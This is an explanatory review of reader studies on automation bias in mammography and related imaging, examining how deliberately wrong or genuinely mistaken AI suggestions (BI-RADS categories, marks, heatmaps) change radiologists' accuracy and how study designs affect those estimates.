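# How wrong AI suggestions lower the accuracy of radiologists and pathologists

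## How AI suggestions reach a reader and how they are tested

Radiologists interpret medical images such as mammograms, chest X-rays and brain scans. Pathologists interpret thin slices of tissue, under a microscope or on a screen. In both professions, artificial intelligence (AI) software trained on large numbers of past images now displays a suggestion beside the new image. The doctor, whom researchers call the reader, still makes the final decision. Some suggestions are wrong. To measure how much these lower accuracy, researchers have shown readers suggestions that were deliberately made wrong, or cases that the software got wrong, and compared their accuracy with their own accuracy without suggestions.

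A radiologist might open a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and find a smooth lump that contains fat, a type that is almost always harmless. On her own, she would put it in category 2 of BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is, and the patient would return to routine screening. But the screen already shows the AI software's suggested category of 4, which would lead to a biopsy, and a coloured heatmap over the lump. The radiologist may look again and stay at 2, go up to 4, or settle on 3 and ask the patient to come back in six months.

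In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists categories that no AI had produced, using an interface close to a real one. A Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), shows the interface, which loads a mammogram, runs an evaluation and overlays a heatmap that the reader can switch off.

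How much hangs on a step or two of the scale is plain from the categories that the American College of Radiology (ACR) lists in its 2025 manual:

| Category | Meaning | What follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More images, or comparison with earlier ones | Not given |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
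| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Tissue diagnosis | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Clinical follow-up and treatment | Not given |

Category 4 covers a wide range of probabilities, so the manual splits it into 4A, 4B and 4C, divided at 10% and 50%. According to the review *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, the 2025 edition kept the definitions and probability ranges of categories 0 to 5, so these categories mean the same in earlier experiments as they do today.

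### What the reader decides, and what the software shows

Nearly everyone who is screened is healthy, and the reader decides only whether to call the woman back for more tests, which is a coarser choice than the scale offers. Radiologists may assign category 3 only after a full diagnostic work-up, so it isn't available at that stage. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) explains that in Sweden two radiologists read each mammogram. If either of them flags it, two radiologists discuss it and choose between a recall and a letter telling the woman that she is healthy.

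A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to decide several things, such as whether a lung has collapsed, whether there is pneumonia, and whether a small shadow could be a tumour. Software can be right about one of these and wrong about another on the same image. A pathologist examining a biopsy decides whether the tissue contains cancer and, if it does, its type and grade (how aggressive it looks). Because the biopsy usually settles whether a radiologist's suspicion was correct, there tend to be fewer later checks that could catch a pathologist's mistake.

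The software may give a category, a score or an outlined region, and products often combine these. Lunit's Insight MMG, which Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested, scores each of the four standard mammogram views from 0 to 100 and uses the highest score for the whole examination. If a score reaches 10, it also marks the place on the image. A separate cut-off of 40 determines whether the examination is flagged.

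That cut-off came from an earlier study, which chose it to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that readers or AI programs correctly call negative, and sensitivity is the share of diseased cases they correctly call positive. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show example images of a breast with cancer and a healthy breast that both scored 40, so any cut-off would misclassify one of them.

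A screen with no marks is also an AI output. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical decision software, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. The absence of an alert does lower the odds of disease if the detector rarely misses, but readers may draw this inference without knowing how often the software misses. *MDEF-AI* predicts, on theoretical grounds, that the inference grows stronger as trust in the system grows.

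Software can also be used at different points in the work. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, lists first-reader, concurrent, second-reader and triage use. In concurrent use, the suggestion is on the screen while the reader looks at the image. In second-reader use, it appears after the reader has formed a view. In triage, the software sorts the queue before anyone opens an image.

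### Wrong outputs and automation bias

An AI output is wrong when it contradicts the reference diagnosis, which is the best available account of what the patient had. A false alarm reports disease where there is none. A false all-clear reports no disease, or shows nothing, when disease is present. A wrong category puts the case at the wrong point on a scale, which may not affect the patient. A suggested 5 in place of a true 4 leads to the same biopsy, but a 2 in place of a 4 has the same effect as a false all-clear.

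Whether a study counts harmless errors depends on how it scores answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents (doctors in specialist training), grouped categories 1 and 2 together, kept 3 separate, and grouped 4 with 5. It counted an answer as accurate if it fell in the correct group, so answering 5 when the correct category was 4 was not an error. A study that requires the exact category would mark the same answer wrong, so accuracy percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

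*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, defines the term as the tendency to over-rely on automation. In practice, the reader favours the machine's suggestion over other evidence, including what they see themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reader acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy of a harmless lump because the software suggested category 4. In an error of omission, the reader fails to act because nothing prompted them to, for example by missing a cancer that the software left unmarked.

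Explicit reassurance from the software is hard to classify as either omission or commission. A radiologist who downgrades a cancer because the software suggests a score of 2 has followed wrong advice, which sounds like commission, but the result is a missed cancer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, classifies that case as omission. Sorting errors by the direction of the software's mistake is safer than relying on these labels.

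Anchoring is the tendency to move toward a value one has already seen when forming or revising a judgement. The radiologist who ended on a 3, between her own 2 and the suggested 4, would be a typical case. Anchoring can happen just as well when the value comes from a colleague, whereas automation bias depends on it coming from a machine. Most reader studies cannot separate the two, because the value always comes from a machine.

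*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had residents grade mammograms, showed them the AI output, let them revise, and asked the reasons for any change. Those who changed a category gave a fairly even mix of reasons: the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. People are not especially good at explaining their own reasoning, but the difference matters because feeling surer when the software agrees, unlike looking again at a finding, makes no use of the image.

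### How a reader study works

Researchers test AI suggestions by having readers interpret cases with known diagnoses, once without AI output and again with it, and comparing the results. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, for example, used 758 screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, 379 from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 from women who stayed healthy. The reference diagnoses came from a regional cancer registry, which relies on pathology. Three breast radiologists double-read the whole set without AI, discussing flagged cases as they would in a screening programme. After a six-week washout period, meant to let them forget the images, they repeated the process with the software's scores and marks on the screen.

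Half of those women had cancer, a far higher share than in screening. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, finding 379 cancers would require screening about 76,000 women, too many for a few radiologists to read all the mammograms twice. Researchers therefore use an enriched test set, which contains far more disease, or far more AI errors, than occur in practice.

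Enriching a test set with cancer cases can change how radiologists read it. When radiologists first read these mammograms in ordinary screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. The study radiologists, also unaided, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold for flagging. That is plausible, though these readers also lacked earlier images, biopsy history and reported symptoms, and their decisions did not affect patient care. Unaided reading in a test is still the right baseline for assisted reading in the same test, but it is a poor estimate of unaided reading in a clinic.

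With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The readers missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided and found 16 that they had missed. The share of correct decisions over all 758 women rose from 74% to 80%, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the net increase of 23 missed cancers.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because radiologists don't always reach the same conclusion on a second look, and every reader here had the AI session second. A stronger design has half of the readers start with AI. Still, individual reads changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive six times, and ordinary inconsistency would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

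### Where the wrong outputs come from

Working AI software is right most of the time, so researchers studying wrong advice need a way to get enough mistakes. They can invent the results and present them as AI output, as Dratsch and colleagues did. This lets them choose which cases carry wrong advice and how wrong it is. They can also show the same image with a right suggestion to one reader and a wrong one to another, so that differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. These experiments show how readers respond to advice they believe comes from AI, but not how much harm a particular product does, since its mistakes may be rarer, subtler or easier to spot than the invented ones. Sánchez puts simulated reading experiments among the designs that yield only a "signal" to be tested further.

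Researchers can also alter a real system by shifting its scores or building a known fault into its predictions. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes randomized evidence of this general kind, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points from their baseline. This method keeps the display and most of the outputs realistic and lets researchers study one fault at a time, but they still choose where the mistakes occur.

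The remaining option is to run a working system on cases with a known diagnosis and keep the ones it gets wrong. Mistakes collected this way are hard to invent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with scans of the brain's arteries, the false alarms included a funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches off and an artery that divides and rejoins. Both are anatomical variants that can be mistaken for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall.

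People often misread the same images that software does, so readers may do badly on the selected cases for reasons unrelated to the advice. The only way to tell is to have readers interpret the same images unaided. Real mistakes are also unevenly split between missed cancers and false alarms. In the Swedish set, the software alone failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers but flagged only 15 of the 379 healthy women, which left many false all-clears to study and very few false alarms. Once researchers have picked cases because the software got them wrong, the share of wrong cases in their set no longer reflects how often the product errs.

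### Wrong advice against right advice, and against none

Once the readings are in, there are two quite different subtractions to make. A study can compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under right advice, or with accuracy under no advice. Here are invented results for two groups of readers:

| Accuracy with | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 45% |
| Right suggestion | 85% | 85% |
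| Wrong suggestion | 40% | 40% |

Accuracy is 45 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice in both groups. Compared with no advice, it is 35 points lower in Group A and 5 points lower in Group B. Group B already found these cases hard, so wrong suggestions made its readers only slightly less accurate, and most of its 45-point fall is help they did not get. The fall against right advice combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. Without the unaided readings in the first row, the two groups would look identical, and nobody could tell whether the software had made either of them worse than they were alone.

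An experiment outside imaging compared correct advice, no advice and wrong advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine scenarios each, all containing a prescribing error. The software either raised correct alerts, was switched off, or missed the error and flagged a safe medicine instead. Students missed the error in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, 49.1% with no software and 77.8% with faulty alerts. Wrong advice therefore raised the miss rate by 69.5 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by 28.7 points compared with no advice.

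The rates for the opposite mistake, refusing a safe medicine, were 5.3%, 7.4% and 64.3%. Here the two subtractions give similar results, 59.0 and 56.9 points, because unaided students seldom refused a safe medicine, so correct software had little room to help.

Counting how often readers agree with a wrong suggestion can also overstate its influence. The simulation with residents classed a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, so it included any resident who would have made the same mistake alone. The count is therefore an upper limit on the AI's influence, and estimating the actual influence requires readings of the same cases without AI. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review not limited to medical imaging, found that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a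 control condition.

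## Wrong BI-RADS categories suggested to mammogram readers

Three experiments have shown radiologists deliberately wrong BI-RADS categories. Sánchez regards the one by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In it, radiologists who were new to mammography chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, and for about 20% when it was wrong. It is hard to work out how much of that gap is due to harm from the wrong suggestions.

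### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The 27 radiologists in the experiment believed they were using a newly developed AI product. They read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category. The suggested category was correct for the first 10, which gave the readers good reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues grouped the readers by experience. The groups averaged from five months to almost 11 years of reading mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

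| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers chose the right category for two or three on average, and very experienced readers for five or six. When the suggestions were right, the inexperienced readers, who were five months into mammography, did about as well as the very experienced readers, who had a decade of it. Readers overruled about one in five of the right suggestions, so they were not simply copying them.

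Suggestions that were too high also swayed less experienced readers more. On the study's measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 for these suggestions, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. The difference between the two less experienced groups was barely statistically significant (P = .044), and the difference between the least and most experienced groups was clearer (P = .009). These comparisons between groups don't show that radiologists in general are swayed more by suggestions that are too high than by ones that are too low.

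The confidence ratings help explain the pattern. Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS ratings a median of two. A reader with those beliefs who disagrees with the AI will sensibly conclude that the mistake is probably their own. Dratsch and colleagues also worried that readers who have come to trust a system may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them," as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Reading times shortened during the experiment for both inexperienced and very experienced readers, which would fit that concern but would fit equally well with readers getting used to a new interface.

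### How accurate the readers would have been alone

Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided arm, which they acknowledged as a limitation, so the 60-point fall is only a fall against right advice.

The results still put limits on how much accuracy readers lost compared with reading without AI advice. If right suggestions made nobody worse, the inexperienced readers' unaided accuracy on comparable mammograms was at most about 80%. If wrong suggestions made nobody better, it was at least about 20%. On those assumptions, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by between zero and 60 points. With five months of experience, they would probably have scored some way below 80% unaided. The very experienced readers were probably nearer the top of their range. If so, most of their 37-point fall is a real loss compared with unaided reading, and the groups differ less in harm than the table suggests. The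 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. Unaided readings would have settled both points.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment by some of the same researchers. In it, 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions. The researchers again invented the AI, and they told participants that it was real. Of the 30 suggestions that each radiologist could see, eight were wrong, four of them too high and four too low. Six were off by one BI-RADS category, and two were off by two.

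In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy was 78% with right suggestions and 28% with wrong ones. The figures from Dratsch and colleagues are very close, averaging about 81% and 27% across all 27 readers. However, the radiologists in the Rezazade Mehrizi study had to press a button to see the suggestion, and in 16% of tasks they didn't. Their accuracy was 61% in those tasks and 65% when they looked at the suggestion.

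If 61% is a fair estimate of unaided accuracy, right suggestions raised it by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 33, about two thirds of the 50-point gap between right and wrong advice. This estimate is rough because the radiologists chose when to skip the suggestion. Most of their correct decisions without it were on breasts that were plainly normal or plainly abnormal, which would make 61% too high a baseline for harder cases. They also spent less time on these readings, which might make it too low. Every participant saw the same eight wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts, so differences in difficulty could again explain some of the gap. A loss of about 30 points is only a reasonable guess from these data.

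The AI's suggestions in this experiment were right 73% of the time, while the radiologists were right 64% of the time. When a radiologist disagreed with the AI, the radiologist was wrong in 70% of cases. Trusting the suggestions less in general would therefore have lowered accuracy in this experiment. The radiologists had no way to tell which eight suggestions were wrong.

### How a suggested category pulls a reader

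Anchoring can be described as a weighted average of the reader's first impression and the suggested value. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, and found a moderate but statistically significant weight on the AI's figure.

A percentage can move by any amount, but a BI-RADS category has to be a whole number, and this changes how the pull shows up. Suppose a radiologist's impression of a lump falls at 3.3 on the scale, so that alone she would answer 3. The software suggests 4, and she gives that suggestion a weight of 0.3. Her revised impression is 0.7 × 3.3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.51, and she answers 4. If her first impression had been a firm 3.0, the same suggestion would have moved her only to 3.3, and her answer would have stayed the same. (The numbers are invented, and the real categories aren't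 evenly spaced.)

A modest pull toward the software's suggestion changes many answers when the reader's impression is near the boundary between two categories, and none when she is sure. Even a reader who gives the software little weight will therefore sometimes adopt a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion is two categories off, she may instead choose the category in between. For example, if her impression is 2.2 and the software suggests 4, the same weighting gives 2.74, which rounds to 3. The software has then caused an error even though she did not agree with it. That error would lower the accuracy measured in a study, but it would not be included in a count of answers that match the wrong suggestion.

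In the decisions that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues recorded, the radiologists' average error tracked both the size and the direction of the AI's error, and it was largest on the two breasts where the suggestion was off by two categories. Decisions were too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high. The low errors were more frequent and are also more dangerous, since a grade that is too low can leave a cancer without a biopsy. However, there were only four suggestions of each type, so one unusual case can shift the percentages a good deal. In one such case, the tenth, a suggestion that was too high for the left breast had no visible effect on the radiologists.

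*Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* reports that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information, and that they reached their final estimates by adjusting their initial ones. An AI-suggested category may influence readers more than other anchors because they have reasons to believe it, such as ten correct suggestions in a row.

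An error of one category is particularly hard to spot. A radiologist can check a suggested mark by looking there for a lump, but a category is a judgement about probability, so nothing in the image plainly shows that it is wrong. The boundary between categories 3 and 4 is a 2% chance of cancer, and nobody can see the difference between 2% and 3%. Radiologists also grade the same mammogram differently, so a suggestion one category away looks like a disagreement they might have with a competent colleague. The biopsy or follow-up that would reveal the mistake comes days or months later, if at all.

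Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues kept most of the wrong suggestions close to the correct category because they expected that many large errors would make the radiologists distrust the system altogether. Their timings suggest that catching an error takes effort. Radiologists who looked at a wrong suggestion and still answered correctly spent 89 seconds on the mammogram on average, compared with 79 seconds for all tasks. But those who followed a suggestion that was too high spent even longer, 113 seconds. They evidently hadn't just clicked through, and they may have spent some of that time finding something in the image to justify the higher category.

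### Shifting real suggestions by one category

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists at a single centre read the same 200 mammograms in three sessions between March and June 2024. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with an AI's suggested categories, and finally with the categories and heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, "enough to be plausible, not enough to be obviously wrong", without telling the radiologists.

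Six readers each graded 200 mammograms, 60 of which (30%) came with a suggestion shifted to a wrong BI-RADS category, giving 360 decisions on shifted suggestions. In 180 of these, readers saw the suggestion before grading the mammogram. They followed it in 65 (36.1%), which the researchers classed as automation bias. In the other 180, readers recorded a grade before seeing the suggestion. In 61 of these (33.9%), they changed a correct first grade to the wrong suggested one, which the researchers classed as anchoring.

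The two similar rates measure different things. Where readers saw the AI's category first, as in the simulation with residents, the count includes those who would have chosen the wrong category anyway. AuntMinnieEurope gives the readers' unaided accuracy on the unshifted mammograms as 86.2%. If they were equally accurate on the shifted ones, they would have been wrong without AI in about 25 of the 180 decisions. Even if all those mistakes had matched the shifted category, about 40 of the 65 "biased" decisions would remain, or 22% of the total. That estimate is shaky because the accuracy figure may refer to the diagnosis, and readers might match an exact category less often than they get the diagnosis right. The researchers' data must already allow a better estimate, since each reader graded all 200 mammograms without AI in the first session. One could count how often that unaided grade was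 already the wrong one that the software later suggested.

When readers graded the mammogram before seeing the AI's suggestion, this problem largely disappears, because 61 of the 180 decisions went from right to wrong within a single reading, after the wrong suggestion appeared. Unless readers also corrected many of their own mistakes, their accuracy on these cases fell by nearly 34 points between their first and final grades. Some of the 180 first grades were already wrong, so readers must have abandoned more than 34% of their correct ones. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a wrong category makes radiologists less accurate than they are alone.

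Shifting the output of a working AI may not always have made it wrong. If the AI's category was already one step too high, moving it down a step would have corrected it. How often this happened depends on how accurate the AI was and whether the researchers checked each shifted category against the reference diagnosis.

The rates do not apply to clinical practice, and according to AuntMinnieEurope the researchers present them as evidence of the direction of the effect and of whether it can be changed. They deliberately gave the AI a far higher error rate than a product in use would have. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, the same proportion that seems to have made Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers quicker to flag cases. A reader who expects cancer in every other case has less reason to question a suggested BI-RADS 4 on a healthy breast, and more reason to question a suggested 2 on a diseased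 one. The six radiologists included two at each of three levels of experience. The least experienced pair followed the AI in 41.7% of AI-first decisions and the most experienced pair in 30.0%, a difference of seven decisions out of 60.

### Heatmaps and prior warnings

In the third session, the readers also saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. Both kinds of error fell by about half.

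| When the suggestion appeared | Category only | Category and heatmap | Odds ratio from the counts | Reported adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's own grade | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 (0.44–0.71) |
| After the reader's own grade | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) |

The last two columns do not agree well. An odds ratio compares the odds of an error under two conditions. The odds were 65 to 115 (0.57) with the category alone and 32 to 148 (0.22) with the heatmap, which gives a crude odds ratio of 0.38. AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted ratio of 0.56, which would lower an error rate of 36.1% to about 24%, but the researchers observed 17.8%. In both rows, the crude ratio is outside the interval for the adjusted ratio.

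A model that adjusted only for differences between readers and between cases would normally move the odds ratio further from 1, but here the adjustment moved it closer. The reported intervals are also about half as wide as 180 independent decisions per condition would give. Perhaps the model also included decisions on the unshifted mammograms, or adjusted for something the heatmaps had changed, such as reading time. The raw counts are safer to quote than the 0.56 until someone has checked in the paper what went into the model.

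A bigger difficulty is that all the readers took the conditions in the same order, with heatmaps last. Because every reader read every case in every condition, they had already seen each mammogram twice by then. They had also been through a session in which nearly a third of the suggestions were off by one step. The gap of at least a month between sessions would not have removed a general suspicion that the software's categories were unreliable. Some or all of the improvement could have come from that suspicion, or from practice.

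The heatmaps may also have made wrong suggestions easier to spot than they would be in practice. The researchers changed the category after the AI had produced it. If they left the heatmap unchanged, a reader could have seen a suggested category 4 beside a map that showed little of concern, and taken the mismatch as a warning. When an AI makes its own mistake, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

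Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested heatmaps and avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to separate groups. One group saw only the suggested category, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart showing how much each feature, such as the shape, margin or density of a mass, supposedly contributed to the AI's result. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, often before looking at the suggestion, but opened the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

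A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand over the area most likely to look diseased, so they did not come from a model either. Readers shown a wrong category therefore often also saw an expert's opinion of where to look, and still made mistakes. The readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study could also switch on a heatmap.

The same researchers also tried to influence radiologists' attitudes beforehand. Four groups all had the heatmap and the bar chart. Before starting, one group watched a video about what medical AI does well, another watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third saw both sides, and a fourth saw no video. Again, errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The two parts of the experiment divided 92 radiologists into seven groups of about 13, so a modest benefit from a warning could easily have gone undetected. The warning was also too general to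 help radiologists decide which of the 30 suggestions to doubt, and 71% of the radiologists had never used such software before.

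## Cancers the AI leaves unmarked on mammograms

When the software misses a cancer, it usually leaves that part of the mammogram unmarked. To catch the error, the radiologist would have to notice that a mark is missing, whereas a wrong BI-RADS category at least gives her something to disagree with.

A radiologist searches a mammogram by moving her eyes across the image, pausing where something looks odd, and stopping when she decides she has seen enough. If the AI has marked nothing, she may look less closely or stop sooner, and never see the cancer. She may also look straight at a faint shadow and dismiss it because the AI didn't mark it. Researchers can't distinguish these failures of search and judgement by counting missed cancers alone.

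On average, radiologists are right to be reassured when the software marks nothing. In an invented example, software marks 40 of the 50 cancers among 10,000 screened women and leaves 70% of the healthy women unmarked. About 6,975 women then have no marks, and 10 of them have cancer. That is roughly one in 700, compared with one in 200 among all the women screened.

A radiologist can go wrong when she applies the software's average accuracy to a particular faint shadow. Suppose she gives the shadow a 10% chance of being cancer, and she recalls women whose chance is above 5%. Based on the software's overall record, a missing mark divides the odds of cancer by 3.5, which lowers the chance to about 3%, so she doesn't recall the woman. But software tends to miss faint cancers. If it misses 60% of the cancers that look like this one, the missing mark should lower the chance only to about 9%, and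 she should still recall the woman.

### Older software and two groups of readers

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which preceded today's AI, also marked mammograms. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the CAD output. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of cases that the software had got wrong. Then 19 other readers judged the same cases without CAD. When the software had missed a cancer, readers with CAD called cancer in 21% of their readings, compared with 46% for readers without it.

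That is 25 points lower than without advice, but the comparison is between different radiologists, who vary a good deal in how readily they recall women. The researchers recruited the second group only afterwards, to help explain the first group's results. The gap between the groups was widest on the cancers that CAD had failed to mark. The missing marks may have caused this, but so could a greater reluctance to recall in the assisted group, because nearly all radiologists find the obvious cancers and reluctance mainly affects the faint ones.

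The same researchers later reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. The trial had found no significant effect of CAD on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decision Making* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them, and the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases. For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers (95% interval about 3 to 26 points).

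A loss among six readers on 15 cancers is weak evidence, especially because the researchers chose the subgroups after they had the data. But it shows how an average effect of about zero can hide a loss. In another reanalysis, from 2008, they looked at the individual features that readers had reported and found that some women with cancer were recalled because of a feature that wasn't the cancer. A study that scores whole cases counts those recalls as successes.

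### The same readers with and without AI

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested a current commercial AI with 10 readers from the English National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software showing marks from a score of 10, as in the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. Eye trackers recorded where they looked in both rounds. The journal *Radiology* published the full paper in July 2026.

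The researchers chose cases with many AI errors. The set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed, 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked, 26 cancers that it had marked correctly and six healthy women whose mammograms it had correctly left unmarked. The reference diagnoses came from pathology or three years of follow-up.

Median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It helps to put both results in terms of how many women the median reader recalled:

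| Cases | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% (10 women) | 39% (5 or 6 women) |
| 14 healthy women whom the AI marked | 79% (11 women) | 61% (8 or 9 women) |

The 32-point fall from unaided reading is much stronger evidence than a comparison between two groups, because the same readers read the same images. Differences in case difficulty or between readers can't explain it.

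All ten readers probably found fewer of these cancers with AI than without, although the medians alone don't show this. Taib and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the readers' changes by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. With ten readers, the smallest P value that the exact version of this test can produce is 2/2¹⁰, or about .002, and it does so only when all ten change in the same direction. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives P = .002 for sensitivity.

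Even if all 39 cancers that the Swedish readers lost were among the 118 that the software had failed to flag, the loss would be 33 points. The Nottingham figure is near this rough upper limit, though pairs of Swedish readers could discuss a flagged case, which probably protected some cancers.

### Why the false alarms did no harm

Readers did better on the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the opposite of what automation bias predicts. In the journal paper, the researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. This would explain why specificity didn't fall, but not why it rose, since a reader who ignored the marks would have stayed at 21%.

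Part of the explanation is that readers working without the AI already recalled about 11 of these 14 healthy women. False marks could therefore cause new mistakes in only about three, while there were many existing mistakes to correct. The researchers had picked women whose mammograms the software misread, and people evidently misread them too. The set also had a high share of cancers, at two thirds, which is more than in the enriched set that seems to have made the Swedish readers quick to recall.

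The marks may even have reassured readers. AuntMinnie shows an example in which the software put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that image when they read it alone, and two did with AI. A mark with a score of 35 counts as a false alarm, but the score is below the cut-off of 40 that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used for flagging an examination. A score that low, and the lack of marks on anything else she had noticed, might have made a worried reader less suspicious.

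The two results may have a common cause. In the second round, readers recalled fewer women whose cancers the AI had missed and fewer healthy women it had flagged, as they would if they had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone. The Swedish readers changed in the same way. If the AI caused this reluctance, the harm on missed cancers is real, but the drop in recalls of healthy women does not show that readers are good at judging which marks to believe. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists handled the false alarms well and that their scepticism was reasonably well calibrated, but they still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

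It is uncertain whether the AI caused the drop, because every reader used it in the second round, as in the Swedish study. Readers might have recalled fewer women in that round because they remembered some of the images or felt they had recalled too many the first time. That alone seems unlikely to have halved the number of cancers found, probably in all ten readers, though it could more plausibly explain a third of the loss. A general reluctance to recall women, unlike a response to missing marks, should also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 cancers the AI marked correctly, but the meeting abstract gives no accuracy figures for those.

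The 32-point drop is also imprecise, because there were only ten readers and 14 cancers the AI missed, so each cancer counts for seven points of a reader's score. The test across readers supports the claim that other readers would do worse on these 14 cancers, but it doesn't show that they would lose as much on a different 14.

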